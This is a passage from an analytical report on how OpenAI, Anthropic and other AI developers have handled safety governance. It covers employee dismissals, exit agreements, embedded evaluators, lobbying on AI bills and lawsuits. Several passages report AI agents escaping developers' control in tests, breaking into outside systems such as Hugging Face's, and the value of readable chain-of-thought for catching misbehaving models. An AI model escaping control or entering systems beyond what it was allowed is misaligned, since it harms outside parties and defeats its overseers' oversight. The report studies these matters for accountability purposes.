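The lack of public examples of a committee blocking a release is only weak evidence that these bodies are powerless. Companies keep committee discussions confidential, and a successful veto might look from outside like an ordinary delay. An executive who expects to lose a vote may also withdraw the plan first. The existence of a formal veto is likewise weak evidence that anyone would use it.

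OpenAI could make this much easier to judge by publishing each year how often its Safety Advisory Group recommended against a release, how often leadership overruled the group, and whether the Safety and Security Committee knew beforehand. Anthropic could do the same for disagreements between its management and the directors chosen by the trust. Even a count of zero would be informative if an outside evaluator had checked the records, because readers could then tell a committee that never objected from one whose objections management ignored.

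## What happens to employees and outside evaluators who raise concerns?

Developers keep their committee records private, so the public learns about disagreements over safety mainly from employees who talk. Employees see things that no scorecard can measure, such as whether a safety team gets the chips that management promised it. But those who talk are self-selected. Even a well-run company with thousands of staff will have a few who are alarmed or resentful, and contented employees rarely speak publicly. The number of resignations therefore shows little about how well a company is run. A former employee's account is stronger evidence if it makes specific claims that the company could refute, or if the employee gave up money to speak.

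According to Transformer, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two of them for alleged leaks. Jan Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and the missed computing pledge gives his complaint some support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and that he had given up equity so he could criticise the company.

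### Exit agreements

That month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

The threat could discourage former employees from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out. The secrecy also made their silence unreliable evidence, because outsiders could not tell whether they were satisfied or had been silenced.

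Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. But the clause still mattered in practice, since OpenAI staff had warned at least one departing employee that refusing to sign could affect their equity. Within days of the first news report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

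Anthropic had used a milder version. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged on LessWrong that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and that some had left unclear whether people could disclose those terms. He said that Anthropic had been removing the terms since June, would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns, and had never tied them to vested equity. The last difference matters because companies commonly offer extra severance pay for silence, whereas OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms to stop people raising safety concerns in public.

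In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This is the hardest request for a company to accept, because the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

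### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had argued inside the company for keeping models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reading these steps is one of the best ways to catch a model misbehaving. The researchers worried about new designs that would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

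The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. In August Balesni helped write a proposal that companies agree not to pursue such designs. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets first. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt also worked on that inquiry.

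On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

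The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny leaking, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

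OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement that Financial Express reprints in full. It also says it found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' open letter, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company adds that the three broke policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

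OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the researchers broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. In its statement, the company did not accuse any of them of being The Information's source. The contents of the deleted messages are not public, and neither is what happened to the other employees the investigators questioned. If some of those employees had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the researchers' case would be much stronger.

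Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. It had let the three researchers argue their case for months and had assigned Korbak to the METR inquiry. Over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for slower development, so dissent alone evidently doesn't usually lead to dismissal. A company looking for a leak will also suspect the people who talk to outsiders most, and at OpenAI these included safety researchers. Balesni himself wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

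The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 say it has not given them a written explanation, though it could name the policy each one broke without revealing any secrets. This was the second time OpenAI had fired safety staff in a dispute over contact with outside researchers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, dismissed in April 2024 for an alleged leak, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The public evidence does not settle whether the 2026 dismissals were retaliation.

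Their effect on other employees depends less on OpenAI's motive. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, since nobody outside the investigation knows what the three did wrong, and so what to avoid. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to evaluators. OpenAI would benefit too, because such rules would make a real breach easier to prove.

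### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested. Amodei and Altman both endorsed slowing the pace of AI development soon afterwards. Coxon's warning was about what researchers believe and what AI may do, so it is weak evidence of how well Anthropic keeps its promises.

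David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, around the time of the dismissals, is better evidence on that question. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Mowshowitz quotes much of his resignation essay, in which Robinson argues that new rules and laws will not be enough unless companies also change their culture. He wants AI developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thinks that before companies build significantly more capable models, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

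OpenAI staff replied respectfully. Joshua Achiam described Robinson as sober and not ideological, and called the core of his critique "substantial and correct". He added that practices that had worked for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who posts as "roon", defended iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had said he regretted helping spread that idea because companies used it to justify shipping products with flaws they knew about. Roon called the practice "a massive success" and argued that if scaling models much further is now too dangerous, companies will have learned this through iterative deployment.

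Neither reply contradicts Robinson's description of the company. If his claim about colleagues were false, OpenAI could easily refute it by pointing to a few experienced safety engineers from other industries. Achiam's agreement is also an admission against his employer's interest. California's attorney general went further in a November lawsuit, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). That accusation comes from an opponent in court and should carry less weight than Robinson's account.

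Mowshowitz thinks the culture Robinson wants would still be inadequate for AI much smarter than people. But Robinson is not particularly worried about extinction, so readers who think that fear is exaggerated can't use it to dismiss his criticism.

### Legal protection and company policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence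 that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people who may receive a protected report. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive at OpenAI. Those conversations might qualify for protection if the danger was specific enough, but his conversations with Greenblatt probably would not. The EU's broader whistleblower directive also covers contractors and, under some conditions, people who go public. It was due to extend to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026.

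Companies can promise more than the law requires, but few have published their promises. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the dispute over exit agreements. A published policy lets employees check their protection before they speak, but it did not prevent the dispute over the 2026 dismissals, in which OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the facts.

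Meta is the clearest case of a company enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta said the book was false and defamatory and invoked the non-disparagement terms of her 2017 severance agreement. An arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, without ruling on whether its claims were true. She still testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April. A British member of parliament later said that she faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach of the agreement. Most of her allegations did not concern AI, but Meta's AI staff have reason to read their own contracts carefully, because the company has shown that it will go to arbitration to enforce one.

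### Who pays and admits the evaluators?

Outside evaluators can't lose a job at the developer, but they depend on developers in other ways. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the main difficulty is money, because nobody has settled who should pay for evaluations. Some evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. The non-profit Transluce, for example, is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space.

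An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access. If it writes a harsh report, it may not be invited back, and without access it has little to evaluate. METR and Redwood acknowledged a related pressure in their Hugging Face inquiry, saying they worried about discouraging other developers from similar investigations.

Publication terms vary just as much. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave developers several answers to choose from, ranging from evaluators publishing without approval to the developer reviewing the evaluators' report and publishing it itself. In the latter case, readers may never learn what the evaluators wanted to say.

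More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed a common standard in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want developers to embed several organisations that have no other significant business with the company and keep full editorial control. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Developers should redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. Evaluators' funding should continue even if their report is unflattering. Some signatories would benefit from such terms, including the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, but others are university scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

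### How far have the September pledges been carried out?

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman each promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic brought in a team from METR in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The terms below come from two UA.News articles, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

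| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed questions, models and periods | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property, other non-public information, all results on internal-only models |

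Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and passages missing from the report's public version. METR's staff now have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR can publish without approval and can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. It has published a finding on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

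The main gap is model architecture, which Anthropic told its staff not to share with METR because of the risk of leaks. This is commercially understandable, but a model's architecture may affect whether people can follow its reasoning, which was the fired OpenAI researchers' main worry.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio needs permission to publish its narrower reviews. Anthropic is also using the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies announced a large partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to businesses. Accenture may do competent work, but it would not qualify under the forum's letter.

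OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show an evaluator how staff discuss a problem before the company has settled on its account.

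The four agreements also differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls the scope "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and it probably should not count as outside oversight.

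OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Some of the terms support this answer. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because outsiders know least about those models.

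OpenAI's announcement cites the White House Accord, under which companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement does not mention Altman's much stronger pledge. OpenAI will have kept that pledge late if it grants employee-like access in 2027, but will have reinterpreted it if it treats the Accord's lower standard as all it had promised. Korbak already calls Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

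No law requires either company to continue. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require developers to let in embedded evaluators.

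## How have developers acted when governments proposed binding rules?

Other AI executives asked for legislation before Amodei did. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that he favored creating an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The same month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Such calls carry little risk for a company while no legislature is considering them. A company's position on a bill that might pass is better evidence of its support for regulation, because the bill could bind the company.

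### Positions on particular bills

The first serious test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove a proposed state agency and most of the provisions for enforcement before harm had occurred. Lawmakers accepted many of its requests, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

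| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice | Federal pre-emption of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought changes; denies opposing it | Supported once signed | Signed | Sought relief from state laws in 2025; since September 2026 supports state bills until Congress acts |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Supported | Had reservations, then supported | Signed | Opposed the 2025 proposal |
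| Google | Opposed | No clear public position | No clear public position | Signed, with reservations | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch | No clear public position | Refused | Supported |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No clear public position | No clear public position | Signed the safety chapter only | No clear public position |

OpenAI has the widest gap between its general statements and its conduct. A preference for one national rulebook is a respectable position and could explain why it resisted state bills, but not why Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he was still urging Congress to reject such approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. That same month, Daily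 Sabah reports, OpenAI suggested a multilateral body that could slow frontier development if necessary, so it was more open to a distant international limit than to a domestic one that Congress could have enacted.

Anthropic has supported specific bills most consistently, but those bills mostly imposed light requirements. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that until mid-2026 the company mainly sought transparency rules, because it thought the risks were too unclear for precise regulation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely required what Anthropic already did, so it had little to lose by supporting them. It probably took a bigger risk in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and Amodei publicly opposed it, although the Trump administration wanted it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

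Meta, at least, has been fairly open about opposing the EU's AI rules, which it had not asked for. It refused to sign the EU code, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and said that Europe was heading down the wrong path.

### Money for elections

Developers and their executives also spend money to influence elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began work in August 2025, supports candidates who prefer a single national framework to separate state laws. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. One of the first candidates it opposed was Alex Bores, who was running for Congress and had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature.

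Meta set up its own committees for state elections, and the *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million. Anthropic announced the same month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised about six times what Anthropic gave, but Public First Action had other donors and these figures predate most of the 2026 campaign.

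The Brockmans gave their own money, so it would be unfair to count it as OpenAI's. But Brockman is one of the company's leaders, and in November 2026 he and Altman wrote an essay calling for limits on superintelligence. He could argue that a national framework is the best way to set such limits, but that argument is harder to accept because the group he funded tried to defeat the sponsor of one of the few state safety laws.

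### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that a sheriff served one subpoena at the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had helped draft SB 53. OpenAI asked about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk, and demanded Calvin's communications about SB 53 with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, received a nearly identical subpoena. Both men had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, which state attorneys general were then reviewing.

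Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind its critics. He said that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards. Calvin says that in those comments OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt companies that worked with the federal government on evaluations, which he says would have "gutted" the bill.

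Kwon's explanation covers the questions about Musk's money, but not why OpenAI needed Calvin's correspondence with lawmakers about a safety bill. That correspondence has no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Calvin and Johnston both deny any funding from Musk, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered that question if asked. OpenAI's motive remains unproven, but a small organisation has to spend time and pay legal fees to respond even to an innocent subpoena. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

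### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking a commitment in one can now be illegal. In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law this way, saying the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

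The accusation rests on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026. Under it, OpenAI evaluates each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each risk should get a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that, according to The Midas Project, OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

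OpenAI says it complies with the law. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra the older framework's highest rating. It is much weaker for loss of control, which The Midas Project says the older framework does not assess separately. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, the dispute is about whether it also had to publish them, and OpenAI could resolve much of that dispute by publishing them now.

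*Fortune* had reported a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's answer looks like a reinterpretation, because an ordinary reader might well have missed that condition.

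No authority has publicly ruled on either accusation. Johnston has reason to be hostile to OpenAI after the subpoena, but his case relies on published documents that anyone can compare. The possible penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic, whose sales are public, took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A finding of a violation would matter mainly because it would establish that the companies cannot freely reinterpret their own frameworks.

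SB 53 may also lead developers to write weaker frameworks, since they can be fined only for breaking what they wrote. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about Anthropic, which he sees as writing its compliance framework for the law and its Responsible Scaling Policy "for real". A company may have an innocent reason to keep two documents, since it may want to set itself ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them. But the public is then legally protected only by the less ambitious document.

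### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI under older laws over the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other people's systems. He also alleges that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. He is asking for court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

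According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI counted more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests. Some of these may not have been attacks on outsiders. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack by saying that it had investigated openly and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major laboratory has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. But OpenAI had more warnings before its worst incident, and other companies' failures don't affect whether its statements about testing were accurate. No court has ruled on the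 claims.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Under SB 53, developers decide whether to release their models. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5.

Officials had been moving in this direction for weeks. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos. The government had no specific legal power to block a model and no stated threshold for blocking one. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Export controls gave the government legal force but set no public test for Anthropic to pass.

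Anthropic obeyed the order, but this is weak evidence of its reliability because it had hardly any choice. Its later lobbying is more informative. Amodei had thought the shutdown unnecessary, yet in November he again asked for a law that would let officials block models, this time under clear procedures. Anthropic had just lost its main product for a week or more and might easily have decided that government already had too much power.

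### From September's accord to November's essays

OpenAI changed its position soon after the attack on Hugging Face. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 9 September it called for mandatory national rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. This was a large change in three months, but OpenAI had not necessarily accepted the approvals that Altman rejected in June, because an evaluation gate need not mean a government licence.

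That day OpenAI also endorsed four California bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* says the company had previously lobbied against some of them. OpenAI said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reports that Newsom signed two of the four on the same day. OpenAI's endorsement can therefore hardly have helped those two pass. Its support could make more difference to the other two, which concern biological threats and chatbots used by children.

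OpenAI's requests to Congress included mandatory incident reporting. It had known about the Medicare case since August but reported it only the day after making that request, though it could have reported it earlier without being required to.

President Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Like the 2023 commitments, it has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It usefully includes Meta and xAI, which have had little outside scrutiny. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027 (Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

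Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted that the companies' proposals that September would let them choose their own evaluators and set the terms. The companies did not ask for more oversight by the centre, which already tests some models (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). Stosz now works at Transluce, one of those evaluators, so his criticism does not obviously serve his employer's interests.

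Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further towards meeting this objection. It proposes five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. *Risk assessments.* Developers must assess a model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
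2. *Testing and audits.* A government agency, or a third party it has approved, tests models and audits developers. Officials can block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Developers must give independent evaluators access close to an employee's.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* Developers must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the agency can extend the wait.
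5. *Standards that rise with capability.* Officials can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

The first principle would close the gap in disclosure about internal deployment. Under the fourth, the wait would be at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying out. The fifth closely resembles the pause commitment Anthropic gave up in February, except that it would apply to every frontier developer and officials would enforce it. Those differences are consistent with the company's stated objection to pausing alone.

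Mowshowitz likes the principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect. Developers already test their models, and he thinks a company determined to evade the law could write a compliant risk report that revealed little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want stricter rules. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

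Altman and Brockman's essay for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared hours later. It proposes limits that would change on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and safeguards that a developer must demonstrate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and says the first should test whether people can still monitor the model. The essay calls for "shared standards" but does not ask for a law or say who would stop a company that ignored them. It is less specific about enforcement than OpenAI's request to Congress in September.

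### Regulatory capture and other explanations

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Daily Sabah reports that Sacks thinks Anthropic's hidden goal is to sideline competitors, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same.

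Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its main duties. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal similarly covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI also wants federal rules to cover only a handful of companies and not to restrict open models.

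These exemptions are good evidence against the usual charge that big companies support rules small ones can't afford. A better version of the charge is that Anthropic wants to burden its large rivals, since it already publishes risk reports and hosts evaluators, while Meta and xAI would have to change a lot. But almost any effective safety rule would burden careless companies more than careful ones, so the uneven burden doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere. Its support for tighter controls on chip exports is similarly ambiguous, since those controls would hurt Chinese rivals and also fit Amodei's stated fears about authoritarian states.

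Amodei's proposals differ from what Sacks's theory would predict. A company seeking protection would normally want something in return for accepting federal regulation, such as exemption from stricter state laws or immunity from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei instead wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, and says complying with it should not protect a company from liability. His proposed waiting period would also hurt whichever company is ahead, because rivals could catch up while it waited.

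The companies may also have wanted to attract investors. Both announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers to list their shares, and the researcher Gary Marcus dismissed their talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were using safety to build a "moat" around themselves.

Anthropic asked for powers to halt training 11 days after its shares began trading, and it had supported SB 53 more than a year earlier. If it had only been marketing its shares, we would expect its interest in strict rules to fade after the sale. A listed company still cares about its share price, but a law that could stop its next model is an unlikely way to raise it. The marketing explanation fits OpenAI even less well, because Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, according to a headline carried by Business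 Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

A sincerely alarmed company should ask for stricter rules as evidence of danger accumulates, including rules that would hurt its own business. Anthropic fits this description fairly well, since it moved from supporting transparency rules to supporting mandatory testing after Mythos showed what models could do to software. OpenAI's case is less clear. It changed course after a frightening incident, but the incident also drew scrutiny from lawmakers, journalists and a state attorney general, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

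A company that expects a law has good reason to help write it, but neither Sacks nor Marcus gives much weight to this more ordinary motive. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterms made safety legislation more likely. The wish to shape that legislation explains the timing of the November essays better than the share listing does, and it is compatible with sincere alarm. It also worries Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for stronger action.

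On 23 July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four cosponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting (*Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*). Lobbyists for each developer will propose amendments to this bill or whatever replaces it. Those amendments will be better evidence of each company's position than an essay, which is easier to dismiss as marketing. If Anthropic's lobbyists defend state laws and liability when they could accept a weaker bill, Sacks's charge will be very hard to sustain.

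## Does past conduct predict conduct with more capable systems?

AI developers' governance record already covers eight years, and the amendments they seek to the FRONTIER Act will add to it. The record is mainly useful for predicting what the same companies will do with models more powerful than today's. Such predictions depend on how reliable the record shows a company to be, and on whether the company would behave the same way when much more is at stake.

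### Working out reliability from a record

Suppose reliable companies keep 80% of their costly promises and unreliable ones keep 30%. You know nothing about Hartwell, an invented developer, so you start at even odds that it is reliable. Then you learn that it has kept two of five costly promises.

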